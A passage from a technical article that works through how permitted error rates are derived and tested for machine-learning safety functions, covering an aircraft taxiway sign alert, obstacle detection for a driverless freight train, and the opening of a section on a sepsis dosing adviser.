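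Pai leaves false alerts out of the derivation and assumes that nothing in view resembles a no-entry sign. Pai accepts that this makes the requirements "more optimistic than they should be". A requirement for the false alarm rate would have to limit how far designers can lower the threshold, since pilots who get many false alerts will start to ignore all alerts.

The binomial formula also corrects an earlier result. Dmitriev and colleagues had used the Poisson distribution and allowed the network to miss 19% of images with a threshold of five detections. According to the binomial formula, with that miss rate and threshold the system would give no alert at 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

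One of Pai's ten requirements doesn't fit the others. It limits the share of missed images in a series of 12 to 0.187, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation:

(12 × 0.1 + √(12 × 0.1 × 0.9)) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.187

This allows at most two misses in a series. Even if its misses were independent, a network that misses exactly 10% of images would violate this requirement in 11% of series, although the system still confirms a sign after six misses. The figure could serve as a warning threshold for monitoring, but as a strict limit on each series it contradicts the permitted 10%.

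### Images that fail together

The 12 images show the same sign within 1.2 seconds. Between the first and the last, the aircraft gets 19 metres closer, so the sign appears only 29% wider. If snow covers half of the sign or the sun shines into the lens, all 12 images are affected. If the network then fails on all of them or none, the extra images don't help. A network that misses the sign in 10% of images would then fail to trigger the alert at one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

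The truth lies somewhere between independent misses and complete agreement. To see how much dependence the calculation can tolerate, suppose that some signs are harder than others, so the miss rate varies from sign to sign around an average of 10%. The correlation between two images of the same sign is 0 if a miss in one makes a miss in the other no more likely, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. The beta-binomial distribution, a standard extension of the binomial formula, then gives these results:

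| Correlation | Missing alerts per 100,000 signs | Compared with the limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | A quarter |
| 0.01 | 18 | Just below |
| 0.1 | 810 | 40 times |
| 0.5 | 7,300 | 360 times |
| 1 | 10,000 | 500 times |

A correlation of 0.01 uses up nearly the whole margin. For images taken a tenth of a second apart, 0.5 is more plausible than 0.01, but only measurements with the actual camera and network could determine the actual value.

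As with the stop sign behind a branch, the average miss rate hardly reflects the difficult signs. If there is one sign in 1,000 that the network never recognises, the miss rate per image rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but the alert fails to appear five times as often as allowed, even if the network recognises all the other signs in every image. More images from the same camera would not change this, but a separate detector with different weaknesses might.

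### Specifying without verifying

Pai concedes that successive images are not independent, but replies that the binomial formula serves only to specify the requirements, not to verify them. Developers have to test the finished system on realistic, correlated image sequences against all ten requirements, the first of which is the limit of 2 in 10,000. Pai also argues that random misses lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, one that is consistently wrong. A network that meets the requirements would therefore also meet the safety objective.

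The first argument is reasonable. Engineers often set preliminary targets with a simplified model, and this does no harm if a later test would expose the error. Developers need a target for training, and 10% is a possible starting point.

The second argument fails because a network that misses every tenth sign in all 12 images still meets the requirements for the miss rate and the generalisation error. Consistent misses are worse than random ones, so a calculation that assumes random misses cannot describe the tolerable worst case. The image requirements satisfy the objective "by construction" only if the network's misses are independent, and Pai accepts that those of real networks are not.

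Everything therefore depends on testing the first requirement directly, by counting missing alerts per sign. Pai gives no sample size for that test; the published one is for the miss rate per image.

### How many samples

The generalisation error is the share of wrong answers over all the images the camera will ever record, weighted by how often each occurs. It equals the failure probability defined above for a network that only has to decide whether a sign is there. Pai requires it to be at most 0.124, the value at which the binomial formula reaches the limit. Developers cannot measure it exactly because they don't have all the images, so they measure the miss rate in a test, which may be at most 0.1, and estimate how far the true value might be from it.

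Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem from probability theory, limits this uncertainty. If *η* is the number of independent samples and *ε* the tolerated difference between the measured and the true error, then the probability *δ* of a larger difference is at most 2e^(−2*ηε*²). Solving for the number of samples gives:

*η* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) ÷ (2*ε*²)

For *ε*, Pai takes half the distance between the two limits as a safety margin, which gives 0.5 × (0.124 − 0.1) = 0.012. For *δ*, Pai chooses 0.001:

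*η* ≥ ln(2,000) ÷ (2 × 0.012²) = 7.601 ÷ 0.000288, and therefore *η* ≥ 26,393

If the network misses 10% of 26,393 independent images, its true miss rate is almost certainly below 11.2%. Pai sets *δ* to 0.001 to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective. This choice is arbitrary, because *δ* is the probability that a test result is misleading, while the safety objective concerns the rate at which alerts fail in service.

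The theorem holds for any distribution, so it requires more samples than most cases need. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative. This approximation requires about 6,800 samples with the same tolerance and a miss rate near 10%. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 6,600 without the safety margin.

But the 26,393 images must be independent samples. Developers could collect that many by taking about 12 images on each of 2,200 approaches to signs, but if the images from one approach are nearly identical, they have little more than 2,200 independent samples. To be safe, they should use one image per approach, which requires 26,393 approaches.

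With that many approaches, developers could test the alert itself. If the alert is missing at a share *q* of signs, the probability of *N* approaches without a missing alert is (1 − *q*)^*N*. To be 95% confident that *q* is below the limit, developers need this probability to be at most 5% when *q* equals the limit, which requires *N* ≈ 3/*q*. For a limit of 2 in 10,000, as at the filling station, they need about 15,000 approaches with no missing alert, or about 24,000 with one. At 99.9% confidence, which corresponds to Pai's *δ*, they need about 34,500 with no missing alert.

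This test needs no assumption about the 12 images, because each approach counts once. It is also practical. At two signs per flight, 15,000 approaches take 7,500 flights, which twenty aircraft flying four times a day each would complete in about three months, with the camera recording and the alert switched off. The approaches would have to cover enough different airports and weather conditions.

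### If the system brakes by itself

The original system can also apply the brakes, but Pai excludes this function. Including it would change the derivation in several places.

With automatic braking, the aircraft does not have to wait for the pilot to react, so it needs only 20 of the 85 metres to stop. This leaves over 4 seconds for detection, or about 40 images. But false detections become more dangerous. A false alert annoys the crew, while false braking at 6 metres per second squared can throw cabin crew to the floor or stop the aircraft where another one is about to pass. The hazard analysis would have to grade false braking separately, probably as at least major, because people could be injured.

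The severity of a missed sign depends on whether the pilots still look for signs themselves. If they do, and the system's braking only backs them up, a miss may be minor. If the aircraft taxis on its own, the network is the main safeguard. Dmitriev and colleagues assign level D to a system that only displays signs to the pilots, level C to one that warns or brakes, and level B or A, depending on the aircraft, to one that guides autonomous taxiing.

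The next table carries Pai's calculation through all four classes. It assumes that the network's misses keep the same share of the total and that the system still needs 6 detections out of 12:

| Severity of a miss | Permitted misses per sign | Permitted misses per image, if independent | Approaches needed without a missing alert (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 12.4% | 15,000 |
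| Major | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.2% | 1.5 million |
| Hazardous | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.1% | 150 million |
| Catastrophic | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.6% | 15 billion |

According to the formula, a network that misses a sign in 1.6% of images would be good enough to prevent a catastrophe. Making the objective a million times stricter reduces the permitted miss rate by a factor of only eight. This happens only because the formula assumes that misses are independent, and so multiplies the small probabilities of at least seven of them. Developers can catch the resulting error with a direct test at the minor level, but at the higher levels, where a failure would do more damage, they can't collect enough approaches and would have to rely on the assumption.

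For level C, Dmitriev and colleagues therefore use a different system design, with two networks of different architectures and a monitor that compares their answers. Different people programmed the networks in different languages and trained them on images from two flight simulators. If the networks disagree about the type of sign or its position, the monitor marks the output as invalid. The researchers argue that each network then needs to meet only level D.

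Such a monitor protects well against false detections but not against missed signs. If each network independently misses the sign in 10% of images, both detect it in only 81%, so the pair misses it in 19%. In Pai's alert, which requires six detections, this would raise the failure probability from 5 in 100,000 to about 3 in 1,000. The pair helps against misses only if the aircraft does something safe when the networks disagree, such as slowing down or telling the pilots to look for a sign.

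The test images also have to match the new task. The data requirements for the two networks cover three American airports, four times of day from dawn to dusk (but not night), and fair weather, rain, snow and fog. The signs are 10 to 16 metres away, so good results on these images are no evidence that a network can recognise a sign at 85 metres.

A pilot's ability to intervene does not always make a failure less severe. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a research report for the FAA, examines a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the middle of the runway after touchdown. It rates the system's failure as catastrophic (level A), even if a human can override the autopilot. In Pai's example the pilots are steering and get a warning, whereas here they would have to notice an autopilot error and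 correct it at landing speed.

Paul and colleagues use three cameras, each with its own network. If all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles, the flight computer must report a failure. They don't derive a permitted error rate for the networks. The network they examine was trained on simulated images of a single runway, and its average squared error at night is more than four times its afternoon value. Three copies of it could output the same wrong position in the dark, and the comparison would not detect the error.

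### Rules for machine learning in aircraft

Neither Europe nor the United States has finished its rules for certifying such systems. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, describes the four levels of AI that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes. At level 0, AI processes information without influencing decisions. At level 1 it assists people, at level 2 it decides or acts under human oversight, and at level 3 it works with little or no human intervention. Pai's alert belongs to level 1, and automatic braking under the pilots' supervision would belong to level 2. The severity classes still determine how dependable a function must be, since the AI levels only describe how people and the machine divide the work.

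In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover levels 1 and 2 and models that learn from a fixed set of data. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA intends to add reinforcement learning and generative AI later. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would build the specifications into the rules for each area of aviation. EASA published a new draft of its technical guidance in June 2026.

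EASA wants developers to link their evidence about a model to the safety assessment of the aircraft, as Pai attempts to do. It also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and asks whether people can realistically play the role developers expect of them. For Pai's alert, this means checking whether pilots still look for signs after a year with a system that nearly always warns them. If they don't, the minor rating no longer applies and the permitted miss rate must be lower.

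The FAA holds that the safety of systems that learn "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance" (*Technical Discipline*, the FAA's page about its work on machine learning). Weitering (2024) points out in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that the FAA's 2024 roadmap sets no dates for introducing AI, whereas EASA, in its own roadmap, expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050. The FAA has since sponsored research such as the report by Paul and colleagues, which is not official policy.

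Manufacturers on both sides of the Atlantic are waiting for a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Working group WG-114 of the European standards body EUROCAE and committee G-34 of its American counterpart, SAE International, are writing it together. Their members include manufacturers and regulators, and parts of Pai's method have informed the committees' work. The draft was open for comments in August and September 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft and gives a later target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

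## A driverless freight train that must detect obstacles

Like aviation rules, European railway law links permitted failure rates to the severity of the consequences, but it also lets a company justify a requirement by comparing its new system with one that people already accept. Researchers have applied both methods to detecting obstacles on the track and arrived at very different requirements.

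Trains without staff run mainly where hardly anything can get onto the track. According to *Aufprall- und Überfahrerkennung im automatisierten Schienenverkehr* (2025), a German article on impact detection, more than 80 metro lines in 48 cities are equipped to run without staff, but on main lines only the Australian mining company Rio Tinto runs such trains. Ordinary lines have level crossings, fallen trees and people taking short cuts. The protected values are the lives and health of these people and of anyone in a road vehicle or another train, as well as the cargo and the environment. The protection objective is to prevent collisions caused by a failure to detect an obstacle.

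### Three principles for accepting a risk

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) covers technical, operational and organisational changes to a railway. If a change is significant for safety, the company has to identify the hazards, show that their risks are acceptable, and have an independent body assess the work. It can choose between three principles, and the assessors may not impose one:

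- **Codes of practice:** If widely recognised rules cover a hazard and the company follows them, the risk counts as acceptable without further analysis.
- **Comparison with a reference system:** The company shows that its system is at least as safe as a similar one that has proved itself in use. The reference system must still qualify for approval today, have similar functions and interfaces, and work under similar conditions.
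- **Explicit risk estimation:** The company estimates how often harm will occur and how severe it will be, and compares the result with a criterion based on law.

Since 2015, the regulation has included such a criterion for technical failures. If a failure can lead directly to an accident that typically kills several people, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour is low enough. If the accident typically affects very few people but kills at least one, a rate of 10⁻⁷ per operating hour is low enough. "Directly" means that nothing else has to fail. Where another barrier could still prevent the accident, the company may justify a less strict target.

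Engineers also use three older principles. British law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). According to the British rail regulator, ORR, companies must take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The French principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*) requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one. Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), according to Global Railway Review, limits the risk to each individual. It starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children aged 5 to 15, which is about 2 in 10,000 a year. A single technical system may add at most a twentieth of this, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

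No code of practice is sufficient for a camera with a neural network, because the European railway standards were written for conventional software and electronics. The remaining options are comparison with a reference system and explicit risk estimation.

### Why one missed obstacle in 10 million hours

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) uses explicit estimation for a freight train that travels at up to 120 km/h on the open network with no staff on board. The hazard is that the detection system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. The paper sets the tolerable hazard rate, which is the highest rate at which this hazard may occur, at 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in 10 million hours. This is the upper limit of SIL 3. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year would miss one obstacle every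 two years.

They justify this rate by arguing that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. The rate matches the regulation's target for accidents that affect very few people. ATO-RISK, a German research project on risk acceptance, also concluded that obstacle detection needs SIL 3 at most.

This reasoning is about the people on board, but a driverless freight train has none. It endangers people on the track, at level crossings and in other trains. If the train hits a bus, or derails in front of a passenger train, it can kill many people. The regulation bases the target on the "most credible" consequence, so a rare worst case doesn't set the target. For a line without level crossings, 10⁻⁷ is easy to defend. If the train crosses busy roads or carries chlorine through a town, the company would need a good argument for not using 10⁻⁹.

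### Six detectors for one track

As with the saw, the permitted miss rate depends on how often there is something to detect. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that an obstacle or a badly degraded image occurs twice in 24 hours. With *p* for the probability that the system misses it:

2/24 per hour × *p* ≤ 10⁻⁷ per hour, and therefore *p* ≤ 1.2 × 10⁻⁶

The system must miss no more than one obstacle in about 830,000. According to the studies that Gleirscher and colleagues cite, current image classifiers miss at least 2%, which is almost 17,000 times the permitted rate.

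The design therefore combines several detectors. Each module has two channels, each with its own camera, processor and power supply. One channel uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing. If either channel detects an obstacle, the module reports one. Three such modules, with different software and different training, report to a voter that brakes the train as soon as the modules disagree. The train therefore keeps moving toward an obstacle only if all six channels miss it or the voter fails.

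Gleirscher and colleagues also modelled faults in the sensors and voters, but these had little effect on the result. Multiplying the miss rates is therefore enough to reproduce it. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles and all misses are independent, the results are:

| Part of the system | Probability of a miss | Misses per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module | 0.04² = 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
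| Three modules | 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The final rate, 3.4 in 10 billion hours, is almost 300 times lower than the maximum allowed. The published paper mistakenly gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for one module; multiplying 2/24 by 0.0016 gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, more than twice as much. The mistake does not affect the final rate, and a single module misses the target by a wide margin with either figure.

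Each of the six channels could miss 10% of obstacles without the train exceeding the tolerable rate. As with the aircraft alert, the requirement is this lenient only because the calculation assumes the channels miss obstacles independently.

The design also multiplies false alarms, and Gleirscher and colleagues derive no limit for them. If each channel falsely reports an obstacle once in 100 hours, and these errors are independent too, the train brakes unnecessarily about once every 17 hours. Each stop on a main line blocks the trains behind it and gives the operator a reason to make the detectors less sensitive.

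### Misses that all three modules share

The case for independence is stronger here than for successive images from one camera, because the modules have separate hardware and different programs. But the calculation tolerates very little overlap. Let *s* be the share of one module's misses that the other two modules also miss:

2/24 per hour × 0.0016 × *s* ≤ 10⁻⁷ per hour, and therefore *s* ≤ 0.00075

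The train exceeds the tolerable rate if more than about 1 in 1,300 of a module's misses are shared by all three modules. With the stricter target of 10⁻⁹, the limit is about 1 in 130,000.

Such an overlap doesn't require a common fault, because some obstacles are harder to detect than others. Suppose nine in ten obstacles are easy and one in ten is difficult, and each channel misses 1% of the easy ones and 31% of the difficult ones. Each channel then still misses 4% on average. Even if the channels otherwise err independently, all six miss a difficult obstacle with a probability of 0.31⁶, or about 9 in 10,000. Since one obstacle in ten is difficult, the system misses about 9 in 100,000 of all obstacles. That is a rate of 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 74 times the tolerable rate and more than 20,000 times the published result.

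Bad weather also affects all six cameras at once. Gleirscher and colleagues expect the cameras to detect fog, snow or a sandstorm, because the images then show no shapes or only noise, and the train would stop. This is plausible for thick fog. In light mist, however, the images are still usable and no camera reports a fault, but a grey boulder may be almost invisible against the ballast. Radar or lidar, which the researchers suggest adding, would help more in such cases than a seventh camera.

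The regulation requires explicit estimates to be robust, so small changes in the assumptions must not lead to significantly different requirements. This estimate hardly meets that condition. Each module may miss 1.1% of obstacles if the modules are fully independent, but only 0.012% if they share just 1% of their misses, which makes the requirement almost 90 times stricter.

### What the independence test can show

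Gleirscher and colleagues know that the independence of a module's two channels needs evidence, and they propose a statistical test for it. For each test image, an algorithm finds the pixels essential to each channel's decision. A chi-squared test, a standard way to check whether two quantities are related, then compares the pixels from the two channels. If it finds a relationship, developers have to retrain the network or change its structure.

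This tests the wrong thing, because two channels that both detect a tree on the track should both rely on the pixels that show the tree. Two good channels will therefore probably fail the test, even if they rarely miss the same obstacle. Conversely, two channels can look at different parts of an image and both overlook a person lying between the rails.

The test also covers only the two channels within a module. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that the three modules are independent because they differ in software and training, but the final result depends most on this assumption.

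Developers would do better to count joint misses directly. Among 10,000 obstacles, two independent channels that each miss 4% would both miss about 16. In the example with easy and difficult obstacles, they would both miss about 97, so developers would notice the problem. A weaker overlap is much harder to rule out. The tolerable rate allows all six channels to miss the same obstacle in 1.2 cases per million. To confirm this with 95% confidence, developers need about 2.5 million independent obstacles without a joint miss. If each train encountered two obstacles a day, 1,000 trains would need almost three and a half years to encounter that many.

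Gleirscher and colleagues also propose sorting obstacle images into classes, so that the network processes the images within each class in a similar way. Testers draw random images from a large collection until every known class has appeared, then continue until an unknown type of obstacle, if it existed, would probably have appeared too. This can reveal types of obstacle that nobody thought of, but it doesn't reduce the number of images needed. Testers still need about 2.5 million images to rule out a type that makes up 1 in 830,000 obstacles, and they can find such a type only if the collection includes it.

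The railway standard for safety-related electronics is also an obstacle to certification, because it accepts redundancy as protection against random hardware faults but not against systematic errors such as those of a trained network. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore recommend certifying under the American standard ANSI/UL 4600. They conclude that detection by cameras alone could already be certified. That conclusion is premature, because the 4% is an assumption based on the literature and nobody has shown that the misses of six such channels are independent.

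### The driver as the reference system

A comparison with human drivers avoids this chain of probabilities. If society accepts trains with drivers, it should accept a machine that performs the driver's task at least as well. Tagiew and Balaji (2025) argue in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* that the EU regulation allows this. The driver has proved acceptable in use, and experts regard a colour camera as similar enough to the human eye for this comparison. If the machine uses lidar instead, its developers must show in another way that it is at least as safe. Both work at the research centre attached to Germany's railway authority, but their article does not state the authority's official position.

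They collected earlier measurements of how far away drivers detect things on the track:

| Object | Typical distance at detection |
|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket, by day | 400 m |
| Car, by day | 300 m |
| Person, by day | 240 m |
| Car or person, at night | Less than 60 m |
| Fallen rock, from Japanese accident statistics | 30 m |

These distances are short for a heavy train. A freight train travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 0.5 metres per second squared needs about 770 metres to stop. If the driver sees a person at 240 metres and brakes immediately, the train will still be travelling at 83 km/h when it reaches that spot. This is consistent with accident data that Tagiew and Balaji cite, in which drivers in one European region avoided only about 28% of collisions in good visibility and 12% overall. The sample was small, and the figure for good visibility could lie anywhere between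 16% and 40%.

Explicit estimation therefore allows the machine to miss one obstacle in 830,000, whereas comparison with human drivers allows it to fail to prevent most collisions. Much of this difference arises because the explicit estimate counts any detection as a success, even if the train can no longer stop. A complete requirement must also specify the distance at which the machine detects obstacles. If it detects people at 240 metres, the train can travel at no more than about 56 km/h and still stop in time. Nobody requires human drivers to be able to stop in time, because the railway relies on people staying off the track.

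The accident data also cast doubt on the assumption of two obstacles a day. Even if nine out of ten obstacles left the track in time, a train with a human driver would have a collision about every six days, which doesn't happen. The two a day include degraded images, which may account for nearly all of them. If a real obstacle appears only once in 10,000 hours, the system could miss 1 in 1,000 and still meet the tolerable rate. A single module, which misses 1.6 in 1,000, would almost be good enough. Three modules would meet the rate even if they shared more than 60% of their misses.

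A good estimate of how often obstacles appear may therefore be more useful than additional detectors. That frequency depends on the route, because a fenced line through fields has fewer obstacles than one through a town. Degraded images would then need their own requirement, for example that the train detects them and slows down.

### 711 reactions to a cube

Making "as good as a driver" a testable property requires measuring how well drivers detect obstacles. Researchers from the Technical University of Berlin and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) did this in two simulators. Tagiew and Balaji describe the resulting dataset, which contains 711 reactions from 43 qualified train drivers. While driving, participants had to sound the horn as soon as they saw a cube at the track. The cubes appeared about 800 metres ahead on straight, almost level track.

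The researchers varied four factors:

- The cubes were 90 or 180 cm wide.
- They were either orange, like German railway safety jackets, or a less conspicuous brown.
- The train travelled at 40, 100 or 160 km/h.
- The drivers drove by sight or with one of two train protection systems.

In the project's final report, *Funktionale Anforderungen an Sensorik und Logik einer ATO-Einheit*, Milius, Cogan and colleagues (2025) found that size, contrast and speed all affected reaction time. Size had at least twice as much influence as contrast. They used the data to build a model that predicts reaction times for given conditions. The project did not include setting binding values for machines.

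The required property is therefore a reaction time under stated conditions. For instance, if a brown cube 90 cm wide appears 800 metres ahead of a train travelling at 100 km/h, the machine must report it at least as quickly as drivers do. For each second of delay, the train travels another 28 metres at this speed, or 44 metres at 160 km/h.

Somebody still has to decide which drivers the machine must match. A machine that only matched the median would be slower than half of the measured reactions, while one that matched the fastest drivers would have to outperform the system that society accepts. The dataset covers 35 combinations of conditions with only 15 to 25 reactions each, so the fastest or slowest tenth in any combination consists of about two reactions.

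We can't derive a permitted miss rate from the measurements, because the researchers haven't published how many cubes the drivers overlooked. Even if the drivers overlooked none and all 711 reactions were independent, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that drivers miss fewer than 1 in 240 cubes. That limit is about 3,500 times the miss rate that explicit estimation allows.

The simulators also differ from real driving. The drivers were waiting for cubes, which appeared every few minutes on most routes, whereas a real driver may see no obstacle for months. This makes the drivers look better at detecting obstacles than they are at work. But a distant object may be less clear on a screen than in reality, which would make them look worse.

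The two simulators showed the same object at different apparent sizes. A 90 cm cube appeared about as large at TU Berlin as it would at 800 metres, but almost twice as large at DLR, as if it were 460 metres away. The factors had similar relative effects in both simulators, but a machine's required reaction time in seconds would depend on which simulator provided the reference. A requirement should therefore specify how large the object appears to the camera, as well as its actual size and distance.

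### Different obstacles for people and machines

The comparison's strength is that it rests on what drivers can actually do, but it assumes that a machine that matches drivers at detecting cubes will match them at detecting everything else. This is doubtful because people and machines make different mistakes. A neural network may overlook a sofa on the track in full daylight because no training image showed one, while a driver who has never seen a sofa there still recognises that the train should stop.

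Suppose drivers and a machine each miss 1% of obstacles. The drivers' misses are spread over dark and distant objects, while the machine misses every person lying on the track, a group that makes up 1% of obstacles. The machine is unacceptable even though its average is the same. A fair comparison must therefore require that the machine is no worse than drivers for any important type of obstacle. Developers then need a list of these types, which can be incomplete, like the hazard lists for driverless cars.

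People who evaluate a detector by watching it may not correct this problem reliably. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, showed participants image sequences in which a simulated AI had marked the people it detected near railway tracks. Participants' ratings depended partly on whether the people it missed were in plain sight or were small or partly hidden, but the position of the missed people relative to the track had the strongest influence. The participants knew that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not assess danger. Assessors who react the same way might be too lenient when the detector misses someone on the platform, although the same weakness could cause it to miss someone on the track.

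Drivers also judge the risk of a collision, and *Beyond object identification* (2024) used interviews with 33 train drivers to examine how they do this. When a train enters a station, a detector may correctly identify everyone on the platform. A driver also judges whether one of them is about to step over the edge, an ability that reaction times to cubes do not measure. Braking often has to start before this is clear, because the braking distance is long.

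The good safety record of trains with drivers also depends on people other than the driver. In *Insights from Railway Professionals* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2025), eight interviewees with experience as drivers, route designers or safety staff in Britain described safety as the result of the whole railway, including signallers, guards and maintenance. A driver who notices a landslip beside the neighbouring track and reports it may save another train. A machine that only monitors its own track could match the driver's reaction time and still leave the railway less safe. Developers who use the driver as a reference system therefore have to list all the driver's safety tasks and assign each one to the machine or to someone else.

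### Later work on approval

Europe's Rail, the EU's railway research partnership, uses both comparison and explicit estimation. *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Foreste and Viacava, 2025) covers the software that drives a driverless train and decides how to react to its surroundings. The analysis first checks whether codes of practice or a reference system fully control a hazard. If not, it derives a tolerable failure rate from the hazard's severity and relaxes that rate where barriers outside the software reduce the risk. For example, a separate train protection system prevents speeding whatever the driving software does.

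The software's designers had assumed that the driving module needed only the lowest level of integrity. The analysis could not confirm this, so the module may have to be redesigned. As with the freight train, the result depends on an assumption of independence, in this case that the barriers are completely independent of the automation. Foreste and Viacava leave obstacle detection to another team, but point out that detection and reaction are hard to separate. An earlier project had identified some of the same problems, but its safety experts did little more than hand their list of hazards to the designers, and several problems remained unsolved.

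Tests with real trains have begun at low speed. Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a train parked itself among other traffic under controlled conditions. The AI detected people, trains, buffer stops and road vehicles, and most of its misses involved distant or crowded scenes. The stereo camera measured distances of up to 100 metres with an error of less than about 10%. With the same gentle braking as before, a train travelling at 36 km/h can stop within 100 metres, so this range may suit a depot. A freight train at 100 km/h would need almost eight times that distance to stop.

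Most of the false alarms came from people standing behind the safety line on a platform and, in curves, from trains on adjacent tracks. To avoid these alarms, the system must know which track is its own. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) derives requirements for a network that finds the track in camera images from a driverless regional train. It starts from known weaknesses of AI, such as incorrect labels, unrealistic synthetic images and a lack of robustness, and sets a testable requirement for each. This can reveal problems that a hazard analysis would overlook, but it doesn't determine how many errors are tolerable.

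Germany is also preparing DIN SPEC 91516, a specification on human driving performance as a basis for AI requirements. *RailGoerl24* (2025), a paper on images from a railway test centre, lists it as forthcoming. Tagiew and Balaji hope that the specification will become a full standard and that their measurements will help set its targets.

Even a train that meets these targets will sometimes hit something, because it often can't stop in time. A driver would usually notice the impact and stop, but a driverless train might continue with a person or a car underneath it, much as the driverless taxi did in San Francisco. *Aufprall- und Überfahrerkennung im automatisierten Schienenverkehr* recommends sensors that detect when the train has hit or run over something. These sensors serve a separate protection objective, which is that the train must not continue after a collision until someone has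 checked what it hit.

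## A treatment adviser for patients with sepsis

It is hard to derive a permitted error rate for an AI system that recommends doses, because nobody can reliably count its errors. Doctors often can't say, even in hindsight, whether a critically ill patient got the right dose, whereas railway engineers can check afterwards whether there was a tree on the track.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluids through a drip to maintain blood pressure. In septic shock, the most severe form, they add vasopressors, drugs that raise the pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* puts hospital mortality from septic shock at over 40%. The protected value is the patient's life and health. Too low a dose can leave the organs short of blood, while too much fluid or too high a pressure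 can also damage them. The damage potential is the death of one patient per wrong dose, but every hospital that uses the same model would get the same bad advice for similar patients.

Researchers at Imperial College London developed the AI Clinician, a proof of concept that recommends doses of both treatments. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, they trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients from Boston. It divides each stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient to one of 750 states in each block, and suggests a dose. It uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns which actions earn the most reward over time. The reward was positive if a patient was alive after 90 days and negative if not. The program learned from what doctors had done and how their patients had fared, because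 it couldn't experiment on patients.

### Risk and benefit

Medical device makers follow ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), which defines harm, hazard and risk as Guide 51 does. It also defines benefit as a positive effect on a person's health, patient management or public health. Manufacturers must set criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard doesn't specify levels. It also leaves the decision to use a device on a particular patient to the people treating that patient.

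ISO's guidance on the standard, which India has adopted unchanged as *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2023), splits the probability of harm into *P*₁, the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and *P*₂, the probability that it then leads to harm. In the guidance's example, a damaged wire exposes a user to mains voltage with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and an exposed user dies with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The probability of death is therefore 1 in 100 million.

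For a dose adviser, *P*₁ is hard to estimate because doctors disagree about which doses are wrong. *P*₂ is also hard to estimate, because many patients with septic shock die despite good treatment and others survive a bad dose. Under the guidance, if nobody can estimate the probability of harm, manufacturers should judge the risk by its severity alone. They should try to prevent the hazardous situation entirely, or at least keep it from leading to harm. How rigorously they must develop the device depends on how severe the consequences are and how well measures outside the device, which for the adviser means mainly the doctor, control them.

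If the remaining risk is too high and reducing it further isn't practicable, the manufacturer may weigh the risk against the medical benefit, but not against commercial advantages. According to BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, if the benefit doesn't outweigh the risk, the manufacturer has to change the device, restrict its intended use or abandon it. An adviser thus needs evidence that patients do better with it. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review from May 2026, finds that most of the evidence on AI for fluid treatment still comes from old records.

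In 2023, AAMI, an American association for medical technology, and BSI published AAMI TIR34971, a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. ISO (2026) followed in June with the technical specification ISO/TS 24971-2, which excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. According to *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by the certification organisation NSF, the specification builds on the AAMI guide and expands its table of hazards, which includes users trusting a device too much. The specification seldom explains how much of a hazard is tolerable or how to measure it. In the final draft, ISO (2025) told developers to set acceptance criteria at the start of development, but left them to find the numbers themselves.

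### Four doses to avoid

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, took the route that starts from severity. They didn't try to define the right dose. Instead, clinical experts used their own judgement and the literature to describe four situations in which a particular dose would be obviously dangerous. The researchers then counted how often doctors had given these doses, in 984,269 decision points from the Boston records:

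| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Times the condition arose | Share in which doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
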